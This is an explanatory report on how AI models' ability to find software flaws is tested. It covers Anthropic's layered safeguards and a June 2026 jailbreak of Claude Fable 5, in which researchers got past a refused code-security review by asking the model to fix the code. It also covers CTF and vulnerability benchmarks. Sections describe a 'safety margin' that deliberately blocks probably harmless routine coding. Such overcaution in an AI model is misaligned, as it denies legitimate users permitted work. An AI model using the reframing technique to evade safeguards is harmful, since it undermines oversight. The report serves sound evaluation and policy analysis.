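# Jailbreak Tests as Evidence That an AI Model Can Find Software Vulnerabilities, and Their Use in Release Decisions

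## What is being tested: the ability to find flaws and the safeguards around it

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, can read a program's code and point out mistakes that would let an intruder in. Security teams want this skill to repair their own software, but criminals also want it to break into other people's. Developers of the most capable models and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) therefore test how well a model can find these mistakes. They also test whether outsiders can get the model to do this despite its safeguards, which are any measures that keep it from giving harmful help. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards.

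According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic's own account, the United States placed export controls on two of the company's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, in June 2026 after a report of a single jailbreak, and the company took both offline. How much such a report proves depends on what the model did and which of its safeguards should have stopped it.

### From a flaw to an attack

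Suppose a program asks for a user's name, sets aside memory for 64 characters, and copies in the input without checking its length. A name of 200 characters runs past the end of that space and overwrites whatever is stored next to it. MITRE's *CWE-120*, an entry in a public catalogue of types of software weakness, calls this a "classic buffer overflow". GCVE's *CWE-120*, a page on the same weakness in another database, counts 5,694 known cases that refer to it. In one of them, the web management page in firmware from the hardware maker ASUS did not check the length of the text that users typed, so an attacker who already had privileged access could crash the web service.

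A flaw of this kind, which someone could use to make software do what its owner does not allow, is a vulnerability. The catalogue entry above describes a type of flaw. Once someone publicly discloses a particular instance in a particular product, it gets its own record in the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) list. The CVE Program's *About CVE* explains that the list has one record for each vulnerability so that professionals can be sure they are discussing the same issue. People in the field call the flaw itself "a CVE". Because CVEs are public, a model may have read about one during training, so rediscovering it is weaker evidence of skill than finding a flaw that nobody had reported.

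Finding the flaw in the example means noticing the missing check. Proving that the flaw exists takes a little more work, because someone has to give the program an overlong name and watch it crash. Developing an exploit, which is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability, takes more work still, because the attacker has to turn the crash into control over what the program does next. Even a working exploit may give an attacker only limited access. A modern web browser, for instance, confines the part that handles web pages inside a "sandbox", so an attacker who takes over that part still needs a way out. Attackers therefore chain several exploits, so that each makes the next possible.

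Finding a vulnerability and exploiting it are separate abilities, and models that are about equal at one can differ widely at the other. A report that a model "found vulnerabilities" therefore doesn't establish whether it could exploit them. Anthropic runs an internal test on open-source software in which a model scores 0.2 for crashing a program through a memory error and 1.0 for taking control of the order in which the program's instructions run. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (a system card is the document of test results that a developer publishes with a model) reports that Mythos 5.1 scored above zero 78.7% of the time, Mythos 5 80.0% and Claude Opus 5 79.4%. They reached the top score 17, 13 and 4 times respectively, on a test with roughly 830 starting points.

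### One model, two questions

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are a single model. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 9, 2026) describes them as two configurations with the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine what it can do. Anthropic put Fable 5 on general release with extra safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. ItLifted relevant safeguards for Mythos 5 and provided it to a small group of vetted organisations that defend important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. When Fable 5's safeguards flag a request, on most interfaces an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic said at launch that users would always be told when this happened.

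Because of this arrangement, measuring how dangerous the model is takes two kinds of test. Capability tests, usually run with the safeguards off, measure what the model can do, while safeguard tests measure what an outsider can get from it with the safeguards on. In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, describes developers testing before they apply any safety measures, to measure the model's maximum ability, and again afterwards, to see how far the safeguards reduce it. Anthropic followed this division. It ran its cyber capability tests on Mythos 5 and published no such scores for Fable 5, reasoning that Fable 5's classifiers fired so consistently on these tests that the model performed nearly the same as Opus 4.8.

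A jailbreak yields something useful only if the model is able to do the task and the safeguard fails to stop it.

| | Safeguard blocks the request | Safeguard lets the request through |
|---|---|---|
| **Model able to do the task** | No help from the model | The jailbreak succeeds |
| **Model unable to do the task** | No help from the model | An answer arrives, but it does not work |

An attempt fails in three of the four cells, so a failure alone does not show which condition was missing. A visible block shows that the safeguard worked, but not whether the model could have completed the task. If the model gives a useless answer, the safeguard may be weak and the model not capable enough, in which case a more capable successor behind the same safeguard would pose a real risk. Because of the handover to Opus 4.8, a tester who gets a working result also has to check which model produced it.

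Test designers can remove part of the ambiguity by choosing tasks that the model is probably able to do. For its safeguard tests on Fable 5, Anthropic chose tasks that its older models Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete. If a tester could not get Fable 5 to do one of them, the likely cause was a block or a refusal, not a lack of skill. But because the older models could usually do these tasks too, a success shows that the safeguard can be bypassed and gives little evidence about whether the tester got anything from Fable 5 that the older models could not have produced.

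Testers measure capability with the safeguards switched off. Even then, a finding that a model is unable to find flaws is provisional, because results depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting the model's best performance through tools, prompts and computing budget. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers have no standard way of doing this, which makes their results hard to compare. In its report on Mythos 5, UK AISI said that a larger budget would probably have improved the model's scores.

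### The layers of safeguards

Developers combine several safeguards. Anthropic lists four for Fable 5: training the model to decline dangerous requests, controlling who has access, running classifiers during the conversation, and monitoring usage afterwards.

The first safeguard is training, in which developers show the model examples of requests to refuse and then reinforce refusal with feedback. According to the Frontier Model Forum, this changes the model's surface behaviour but not its underlying capabilities. Jailbreaks are possible because the model still has the knowledge.

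Access controls change what a model will do depending on who is asking, since a request that counts as misuse from an anonymous account may be ordinary work for a verified one. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which the company reorganised in October 2026, verified security professionals can use its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with fewer blocks, at one of three levels. Defense Access covers work such as malware analysis and is open to individuals. Red Team Access is for organisations that attack systems with the owner's permission to test them. It also covers exploit development and is limited to 75 approved users per organisation. Specialized Access covers authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids and is limited to 25 users, and Anthropic and the US government review each applicant together.

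Monitoring covers a longer period. Anthropic requires all traffic on models of this class to be kept for 30 days, partly so that its staff can spot attacks spread across many requests that look harmless individually.

The classifier is the main safeguard during a conversation, and most of the argument in 2026 has been about it. A classifier is a separate AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. According to Anthropic, Fable 5's classifier works in two stages. First, a small detector called a probe screens all traffic by checking the model's internal activations, the numbers that the model computes while it processes text. Anything suspicious goes to a second language model trained for this purpose, and its output is combined with the probe's to decide whether to block the conversation. This saves money because the second model, which costs more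 to run, processes only what the probe has flagged.

To train the classifiers, Anthropic collected examples of harmful exchanges, altered them to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most, and added attacks generated by automated testers. It weighted the mix towards long tasks in which the model uses software tools step by step, because it believed these tasks are what make large-scale abuse possible. On one benchmark for writing exploits, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, but only after an average of 27 turns.

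### The four categories and the safety margin

Deciding what the classifier should look for is harder, because almost everything in security is dual use, meaning useful to both defenders and attackers. After restoring access to Fable 5 in July 2026, Anthropic published the scheme its cyber classifiers were meant to follow, which sorts requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5, July 2026 |
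|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware and other malware, sabotaging physical equipment, stealing data | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
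| Benign use | Secure coding, fixing known flaws, analysing logs, studying how existing malware works | Allow; any block is probably an error |

Anthropic places an activity in the prohibited category when it considers the activity far more useful to attackers than to defenders. The high-risk dual-use category covers work that security professionals do every day. Whether a request for such work is legitimate or harmful depends on who is asking and what authorisation they have, and a classifier can rarely determine either from the text.

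Finding a vulnerability counts as low-risk if other widely available models could find the same flaw, and high-risk if they could not. This is a sensible measure of harm, since an attacker gains little from Fable 5 if a freely available rival would do as well. But it is awkward for a classifier to apply, because a request to check a file for mistakes reads the same whether the file contains a beginner's error or one that only a top expert would notice, and nobody knows which until the search is over. Which flaws count as high-risk also changes as rival models improve.

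Anthropic deals with this uncertainty by blocking more than it needs to. A trained classifier typically produces a score, roughly the probability that a request is harmful, and the developer chooses the score at which blocking starts. Lowering that threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more innocent work. *Redeploying Fable 5* calls the probably harmless requests that Anthropic blocks on purpose the "safety margin", and says that the company made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. At launch, Anthropic said that Fable 5's new safeguards, including those unrelated to cybersecurity, affected under 5% of sessions. That share rose after June, when a retrained classifier began to flag more routine coding and debugging.

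### What counts as a jailbreak

A narrow jailbreak unblocks one specific behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unblocks a wide range of harmful behaviours with the same technique. Attacks usually take many steps, and an attacker with only a narrow jailbreak has to find another way past the safeguards whenever a step requires a different behaviour. With a universal jailbreak, the attacker can continue with the same technique and repeat the attack on other targets. The distinction is not applied consistently, even within one company. In its June system card, Anthropic reserves "universal" for techniques that unblock most or all cyber tasks at once, but in *Redeploying Fable 5* it applies the word to a technique that unblocks an entire class of harmful behaviours.

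A jailbreak's breadth is separate from its harm, and the difference shows in the safety margin, the requests that Anthropic blocks only as a precaution. Suppose a tester gets Fable 5 to list flaws that several rival models would also have listed. The safeguard failed, because the classifier was supposed to stop the request, but the request fell within the safety margin, so the model produced nothing dangerous. Anthropic calls this a "minor" jailbreak, as distinct from a "narrow harmful" one, and classified every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported up to the end of June 2026 as minor, including the one that led to the export controls.

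The company has an obvious interest in that reading, but its logic is sound up to a point, because a margin exists so that some failures will land inside it. The other side also has a point. A government official who is told that a model will not search code for vulnerabilities, and then sees it do so, has learned that the block is less reliable than advertised and cannot tell from that one result how much further the same technique would reach. Testers would need to try the technique on plainly harmful tasks to find out, because a breach of the margin shows little about what lies beyond it.

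Anthropic has also changed which requests it blocks. With Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, it allowed all users to look for vulnerabilities in source code, the form in which programmers write software, as it already did with Claude Opus 5. It continued to block searches for vulnerabilities in compiled binaries, the machine-readable form in which software ships, because attackers are more likely to be working without the source. When the security company Gray Swan ran an automated attacker against Fable 5.1, the attacker got the model to identify known flaws in code files and, in some cases, to write inputs that demonstrated them. Anthropic did not count this as a failure because its policy by then permitted both, although three months earlier, getting Fable 5 to identify flaws had been enough to count as a bypass.

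Outside testers and the developer can therefore count different numbers of breaks in the same transcripts. Trajectory Labs, a contracted testing firm, spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1 and reported 11 "candidate breaks". Anthropic reviewed them and concluded that in all 11 the model had answered only requests that its policy allows. Four of those sessions still ended in a working exploit, but Anthropic says a second, less capable model supplied the critical steps.

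## The June 2026 jailbreak test of Claude Fable 5

Researchers at Amazon tested Fable 5 in the days after its release on June 9, 2026, and their report set off the export controls. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) says that Amazon promptly told Anthropic what the researchers had found. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about an unrelated matter, and they encouraged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, adding that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models, not only Anthropic's. The government imposed the controls the next evening.

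Neither Amazon nor the government appears to have published the report. Amazon would not confirm that it had run the test. Its spokesperson said only that governments often ask the company about security risks, as reported in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026) and elsewhere. On June 16 the Wall Street Journal reporter Amrith Ramkumar told Sy and Hudgins, in *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, that officials had released few specifics about what had alarmed them. Outsiders must therefore rely on descriptions of the test from people who have read the report or spoken with those involved.

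### What the researchers did

The fullest description comes from Katie Moussouris, founder and chief executive of the security company Luta Security, whom Anthropic asked to review the report. She wrote in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used open-source code with known CVEs and new code in which they had deliberately planted flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to review the code for security problems, and Fable 5 refused. When they then asked the models to fix the code, Fable 5 complied. The researchers took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that test the fixes. Moussouris told the Washington Examiner that the report discussed no new vulnerabilities in real code.

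Her description omits details that a reader would want when judging the result, including the number of programs and attempts, the version of Opus, and how Mythos and Opus responded to the request that Fable 5 refused. She also did not say whether the refusal came from the model's training or from the classifier, which would normally have passed the request to Opus 4.8. Anthropic treats the answers as Fable 5's own, and it should have been able to check this in its traffic records.

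Why Amazon ran the test is also unclear. *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites a person familiar with Amazon's discussions, who said the company was responding to the administration's request for feedback. The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, quotes a Wired reporter's account that Fable 5 runs on Amazon's software and Amazon tests it regularly. He suspects that the White House had asked whether anyone could get cyberattack information out of Fable 5 at all. If so, a single example was enough to answer the question, and the researchers had no reason to try anything harder.

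### Rival accounts of the result

The dispute is over what the researchers got from Fable 5. Nobody disputes that it refused one request and complied with another. Anthropic first gave its account in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on June 12, and gave it again on June 30, when it announced that the models would return. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who is now chief product officer at the startup Corridor, gave his account in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026).

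The most detailed public statement from the administration's side was an X post by David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump and was previously his AI and crypto czar. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarised it. Unnamed sources described the danger in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) and Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

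| Account | What the test produced | What the account rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Moussouris | Patches, and scripts to test them that people made from the output | Her reading of the report |
| Anthropic, June 12 | A small number of minor flaws, all previously known | A report that Anthropic believed was the basis of the order |
| Anthropic, June 30 | A number of flaws and, in one case, code demonstrating an exploit | Two weeks of review with the government, Amazon and others |
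| Stamos | Proofs of concept, but no autonomous attacks | Conversations with technical staff involved in the dispute |
| Sacks | A way past the guardrails that separate Fable 5 from Mythos's cyber capabilities | Conversations with people inside and outside government |
| Unnamed sources | Access to "portions" of Mythos, or to its full cyber abilities | Amazon's findings |

Moussouris's test scripts and Anthropic's exploit code may well be the same thing. A proof of concept is code that shows a flaw is real, and testing a patch takes nearly the same code. For the program that sets aside memory for a 64-character name, the patch adds a check on the name's length. An engineer tests the patch with a script that enters a 200-character name and confirms that the program rejects it. The same script crashes the old version. Moussouris told the Washington Examiner on June 13 that the scripts "could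 be turned into proof of concept code in a multistage process". Her own post two days later mentioned only scripts that test patches. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported that Amazon's concerns centred on proofs of concept, according to several people familiar with them.

The accounts differ on who wrote the code. Moussouris describes people working by hand from the model's output, whereas Anthropic acknowledges one case in which the model produced the demonstration. Both could be true of different cases. The difference would matter to an attacker who lacks the skill to do the manual work. Anthropic has not specified whether the demonstration only triggered the flaw or took control of the program.

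Anthropic's two accounts differ as well. Its June 12 statement did not mention the exploit demonstration, the result that by most accounts worried officials most, although the company had reviewed the report by then. In the statement, Anthropic complained, fairly, that the government had given it only verbal evidence and no details of the national security concern.

The officials' claims are much larger, and they conflict. Axios reported that Amazon had reached "portions" of Mythos and that at least five other companies had also called senior officials. Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had all found a workaround that opened the stronger model's full cyber abilities. The calls don't show that the other companies had found jailbreaks, and Anthropic understood that the government had received only one jailbreak. Sacks argued that a bypass letting people operate a cyberweapon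 could hardly be minor. After three days of talks, officials still believed that users could reach Mythos's more powerful capabilities through Fable 5, according to a Wired report quoted in Political Wire's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds with the White House* (2026).

The officials may have had evidence that they did not release. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the administration had run Amazon's findings past the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, and felt it had "proof". The NSA also took part in the later technical talks, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). No analysis by the agency appears to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the "proof" was that the bypass worked, which Anthropic accepts, or that it exposed Mythos-level ability, the central point that Anthropic disputes.

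The public evidence supports the modest reading much better. Moussouris and Anthropic, the two parties who have read the report and described its contents, both describe small results. Stamos said that nobody could give Fable 5 the whole Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and ask it to find every security bug, and that Amazon did not claim otherwise. None of the officials publicly named a task Fable 5 had completed that required Mythos's skill. Researchers from CAISI, the Commerce Department's model-testing body, later tested both the original and revised safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, which is hard to reconcile with a complete bypass.

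### What the parties had at stake

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, according to Herrera and Nolan, and supplies much of its cloud computing. Amazon stood to lose money if the government acted on its report, so the report is hard to dismiss as an attack on a competitor. This is a reason to believe that the researchers saw what they reported, but not that it was dangerous. Amazon also does business with the government, and thezvi suspects it was partly trying to please the White House.

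The shutdown took Anthropic's newest product off the market while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic also chose Moussouris, apparently the only outside expert to have published a description of the report. She said in an Atlantic article, which Willison (2026) quotes, that Anthropic was not paying her. She sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order, and she created Microsoft's and the Pentagon's first bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws. She knows the subject very well, but she has also spent her career defending people's freedom to look for flaws, so she is likely to give the defensive uses a lot of weight. She believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report, though Ramkumar spoke of "a lot of" experts who had seen it.

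*'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that an unnamed source familiar with the administration's thinking called her a "radical Democrat", which does not address her description of the test. The administration had already clashed with Anthropic. The Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military use of its models, and Sacks had repeatedly accused it of using fear of AI to win favourable regulation. Sacks denied that the order had anything to do with the Pentagon dispute, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). The NSA was not neutral either. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, report that it was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, because Anthropic had been widening access to Mythos.

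It is therefore unclear how much the decision rested on the test. In Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, a person familiar with the matter connected the order to a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the White House had not raised this in its conversations about the jailbreak. Others on the government's side blamed the company's attitude. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking said that Anthropic had at first refused to act because "this is not a real issue". A source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic had never refused to fix anything and had received no details, only a request to take the model down within 90 minutes.

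### Anthropic's replication with other models

Anthropic's main technical reply was to try the same tasks on other models. It found that many less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify the vulnerabilities that Amazon reported Fable 5 had found. All eight models that Anthropic listed as tested could also produce the single exploit demonstration. They were Kimi K2.7, two OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4) and five Claude models (three versions of Opus, from 4.6 to 4.8, along with Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5). The company had also said in its June 12 statement that other public models found the flaws without a bypass.

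If these results are right, an attacker gained almost nothing from what Fable 5 produced in the report, because models already on the market could produce the same output. Anyone with the test code could check this by running it on GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.7, but the code is not public. Anthropic, which had the most to gain from the result, ran the comparison itself. It published no prompts or success rates and did not describe how much help the testers gave each model. Without success rates, readers cannot tell whether a model that "could" find a flaw does so every time or once in fifty attempts, and that difference would matter to an attacker.

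Even if Anthropic reported the replication honestly, it does not establish how far Amazon's technique would have reached on harder code. The code tested was so easy that the output could have looked the same even if the technique had unblocked everything that Mythos can do. The replication does refute the idea that the report demonstrated some special ability. Anthropic's statement that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities" is therefore well supported for the results in the report. Extending that claim to everything the technique might have done would require tests on tasks that the weaker models fail, and Anthropic has described none.

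The administration and Anthropic were largely arguing about different things. An administration official told Axios that the government did not regard other models as national security threats, because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. By that reasoning, it does not matter that Haiku 4.5 can produce the same demonstration, because it has nothing more dangerous behind its safeguards, whereas Fable 5 has Mythos. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued on his calls with officials that a specific bypass did not carry the same risk as a jailbreak that removed all the guardrails. According to Cai and Haslett, this did not persuade Bessent or the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross.

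### What the design can show

Amazon's design was sensible for testing a safeguard. Testers who know where the flaws are can tell at once whether the model has found one. Easy flaws suit this kind of test, as easy tasks did in Anthropic's own safeguard tests.

The same choices make it a poor test of what the model can do for an attacker. The model may have recalled the answers for the known CVEs. A model can't recall flaws planted in new code, but whoever plants them also decides how hard they are to find. Anthropic called the vulnerabilities it reviewed "relatively simple".

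The researchers had also chosen the code, so they knew that each file they submitted contained a flaw. In real software, much of the work is deciding where to look among millions of lines, most of which are fine. Knowing the flaw in advance also makes the model's output easier to check. If a model suggests thirty possible flaws and one of them is real, a tester who planted it will recognise it immediately, whereas an attacker would have to check all thirty.

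The researchers who manually turned the output into scripts understood the code and knew what a working result should look like, and no published account separates their contribution from the model's. A novice might have been unable to use the same output, and an expert might not have needed the model. Measuring the model's contribution would have required giving the same job to people without Fable 5, and neither Moussouris nor Anthropic mentions such a comparison. Amazon did put the same requests to Opus, a weaker model, so Amazon's unpublished results may contain at least part of a baseline.

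The missing success rate matters less for proving that a refusal can be avoided, since that takes only one success, which the test produced. Fable 5's refusal depended on how the researchers described the task, even though the answer to either request would have revealed the flaw. This is a real weakness, and Amazon's researchers needed only a change of wording and no more than a few days to find it. Anthropic says that the US government, UK AISI, private firms and its own staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking these safeguards before the launch. The result was not a surprise, because Anthropic had warned that narrow jailbreaks would exist.

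The test did not show that Fable 5 could find previously unknown flaws, because the report contained none in real code. It also did not show Fable 5 building the long, autonomous attacks that Mythos is known for. Without a measured baseline, the test could not show uplift, which is how much more an attacker could do with the model than without it.

thezvi considers the best argument for the government's worry, which is that if a bear gets out of its cage and eats only two flowers, the trouble is still that the bear was out. He replies that a real danger would be easy to prove. Testers would choose valuable software with an unpatched flaw that Mythos could exploit but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. People who didn't know where the flaw was would then look for it, some using Fable 5 with Amazon's technique and others using the weaker models, to see who got further. This would fix the main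 fault of the June test, whose task was too easy to separate the models. Ruling out luck would take several people and several pieces of software, and Anthropic or the government would have to trust the participants with unpatched flaws. A negative result would apply only to this one technique, but the experiment would have addressed what officials were worried about.

### Fixing flaws and finding them

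Moussouris also wrote that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed", because defenders need a model to repair the bugs in a file, explain why the repair matters and write tests confirming that it works. She argued that any attempt to block this would make the model worse at defence. She expects foreign models and open-weight models that anyone can download, both of which are beyond the reach of US export controls, to match Fable 5 and Mythos within months.

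The government's worry starts from the same fact, which is that the model had to find the vulnerabilities in order to fix them. As Kahn points out, an attacker could use the same process to locate them. A patch also shows where the flaw was to anyone who compares the code before and after. Moussouris is right that finding and fixing cannot be separated, but this shows only that the behaviour is dual use, not that it is harmless or that Fable 5's safeguards had worked. She wrote on X, "It's not a jailbreak", as Ma (2026) reported in *'It's not a jailbreak'*, and she called it "Defense Oriented Prompting". Yet on the same day she told the Washington Examiner that the researchers had been trying to bypass the guardrails. Fable 5 was supposed to decline a security review, and the researchers got much of the substance of one by other means, which is a narrow jailbreak by the usual definition.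 Her real objection is that Anthropic should not have been blocking this kind of work, which is a reasonable but separate argument.

Later events partly support her view. Anthropic retrained its classifier and reports that it now blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, so a fix for that technique did exist. But the fix also flagged more ordinary coding and debugging, as she had predicted. The 99% figure covers only that one technique, and as long as Fable 5 repairs code for anyone, some of what it repairs will be security flaws.

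Whether defenders or attackers gain more depends on things the test did not measure, such as who has the source code. A company that keeps its code private can ask a model to repair it, and most attackers cannot. With open-source software, which made up part of Amazon's material, both sides can submit the same file. Speed then matters, because an attacker needs only one usable flaw and can try it immediately, while a defender has to write, test and release a patch, then wait for users to install it. For CVEs that are already public, a model adds little to what an attacker can look up. The balance is hardest to judge for an unknown flaw in widely used open-source code, where both sides could gain a great deal, and the report had no example of one.

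Many security professionals agreed with Moussouris. On June 14 a group led by Stamos sent an open letter, "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections", to Cairncross and the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, asking them to lift the controls. According to SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*, the signatories argued that the jailbreak had enabled only secure code review, which they did not consider an offensive capability. They added that GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models and Kimi could do the same. Over 40 people had signed by the evening of June 14 and nearly 150 by June 16, including the chief executive of the security company Sophos, the computer scientist Paul Vixie and Moussouris.

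The letter is good evidence that defenders valued this kind of help and were already getting it from other models. It is weak evidence about Amazon's test because, as Moussouris acknowledged in her post, her colleagues had not yet read the report. The signatories also disagreed with Anthropic about Mythos-class models, describing them as "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. Anthropic maintains that Mythos 5 does both more effectively than any other model. If the signatories are right, a jailbreak of Fable 5 would expose little that other models could not already do, but if Anthropic is right, the safeguards matter a great deal and its defence depends on the bypass having been as narrow as it says.

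Moussouris cited a precedent from her own career. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on exports of weapons and dual-use technology, added controls on "intrusion software" that were worded so broadly that they also covered people who report vulnerabilities or respond to break-ins. She spent years in the US expert group that renegotiated the text and eventually won exemptions for defensive activity. The episode supports her warning about hasty rules, but it also suggests a solution that her argument about the model doesn't address, which is to exempt defensive work. A legal rule can do this because it can take account of who is doing the work and why, whereas in Amazon's test a defender and an attacker could have typed the same words.

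## Capture-the-flag exercises and vulnerability benchmarks

Amazon's researchers worked partly by hand, and nobody has published how often they succeeded. Larger capability tests are automated. A program gives a model the same task several times, without human help, and counts the successes. Some of these tasks are capture-the-flag exercises (CTFs), puzzles from hacking competitions in which the player breaks into a prepared system and retrieves a hidden string, the flag. Others come from benchmarks that researchers build from vulnerabilities in real software. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a common scoring rule.

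### One automated run

To turn the program that sets aside memory for a 64-character name into a CTF exercise, a tester installs it in a container, a sealed-off software environment that is easy to wipe and rebuild after every run. The container also holds a file that only the administrator's account can open, and in it is the flag, a new random string. The program runs with the administrator's rights, so anyone who takes control of it can read the file. The tester gives the model a short prompt with the goal, the rules and the program's address.

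A language model only produces text, so a program called a harness connects it to the container. The model writes a command, the harness runs it and returns the output, and the model writes the next command. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) gives each model six tools: one returns the instructions, one runs commands, three list, read and write files, and one submits an attempt for grading. With the name program, a capable model might read the source code, notice the missing length check and cause a crash within a few turns. It would then spend most of the run working out which characters of the name overwrite what, until it controlled the program well enough to open the file.

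The run ends when the model submits the flag or uses up its budget. Lee and Brumley allow 300 turns, each with one round of thinking and one tool call. They avoid time limits because these penalise a model whose provider is slow that day. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) sets a two-hour limit, under which some models completed about eight times as many turns as others. A third option is to limit tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* allows 50 million tokens per attempt at the harder CTFs.

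Scoring a CTF mostly means comparing the submitted string with the flag. Guessing the flag rarely works. CAISI searched its logs in late 2025 and found that models often tried to guess flags from words in the task description but never succeeded. A correct flag shows that the model got the string, but not how. ExploitGym therefore adds a second check, in which another AI agent reads the record of the run and decides whether the model used the intended vulnerability. On 58 runs that experts had already labelled, one judge agreed with the experts every time and another did on 56.

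### One attempt or several

A model may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Testers therefore repeat each task and often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model succeeds in c of n runs, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only failures. Take 10 runs with 3 successes, and k = 5. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten runs, and 21 of them include only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%. The success rate for a single attempt is 30%. Both figures describe the same ten runs.

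The estimate is rough because it comes from only ten runs. If the true chance of success were 30% on every attempt, at least one of five independent attempts would succeed about 83% of the time.

Pass@k is the relevant measure if an attacker can try repeatedly without being noticed, but the single-attempt rate is more relevant if a failure would alert the defender. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that real attackers may get only one try.

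An average success rate is also an unreliable basis for predicting the result of repeated attempts, because tasks differ in difficulty. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* gives OpenAI's results on SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a compiled program does without its source code. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks at the first attempt and 68.7% within four. If every task had been equally hard, four independent attempts would have solved about 96%. The model evidently fails some tasks nearly every time, so more attempts at them add little.

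UK AISI reports the average success rate per attempt, which is the stricter measure. Its suite has 95 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The hardest level is expert, and these tasks typically require more than ten years of experience, according to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. No model could complete any of them before April 2025. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, in April 2026. It succeeded in 73% of attempts at the expert tasks, with five runs per task.

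Solving hard capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges is strong evidence of skill on difficult, self-contained problems. It is weaker evidence that a model can carry out real attacks, because each challenge is designed to have a solution and the model can assume this. UK AISI cautions that even expert-level CTFs test skills in isolation, so it also builds simulated company networks.

### How much the tester gives away

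Benchmarks built from real vulnerabilities come closer to an attacker's work, but they differ greatly in how much of that work the tester has already done. In April 2026, Stanislav Fort gave models a single flawed function and reported the results in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. Fort is chief scientist of AISLE, a company that runs an AI system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) supplies a whole codebase with a short description of the flaw. ExploitBench and ExploitGym start from a known flaw and require an exploit. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) makes finding the flaw part of the task.

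| Test | What the model receives | What it has to produce | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISLE's FreeBSD test | One flawed function, with notes on where its input comes from | A description of the flaw | 1 flaw |
| CyberGym | A codebase and a description of the flaw | An input that triggers the flaw | 1,507 flaws in 188 projects |
| ExploitBench | A codebase, a description of the flaw and the patch | An exploit, graded in 16 steps | 41 flaws in one program |
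| ExploitGym | A codebase, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it | An exploit that captures a flag | 898 flaws |
| CyberGym-E2E | A codebase whose flaw the model has to discover | A triggering input and a patch | 920 flaws in 139 projects |

Giving a model more information does not always make a test easier. ExploitBench reveals exactly where the flaw is, but most models still fail at what they have to do next.

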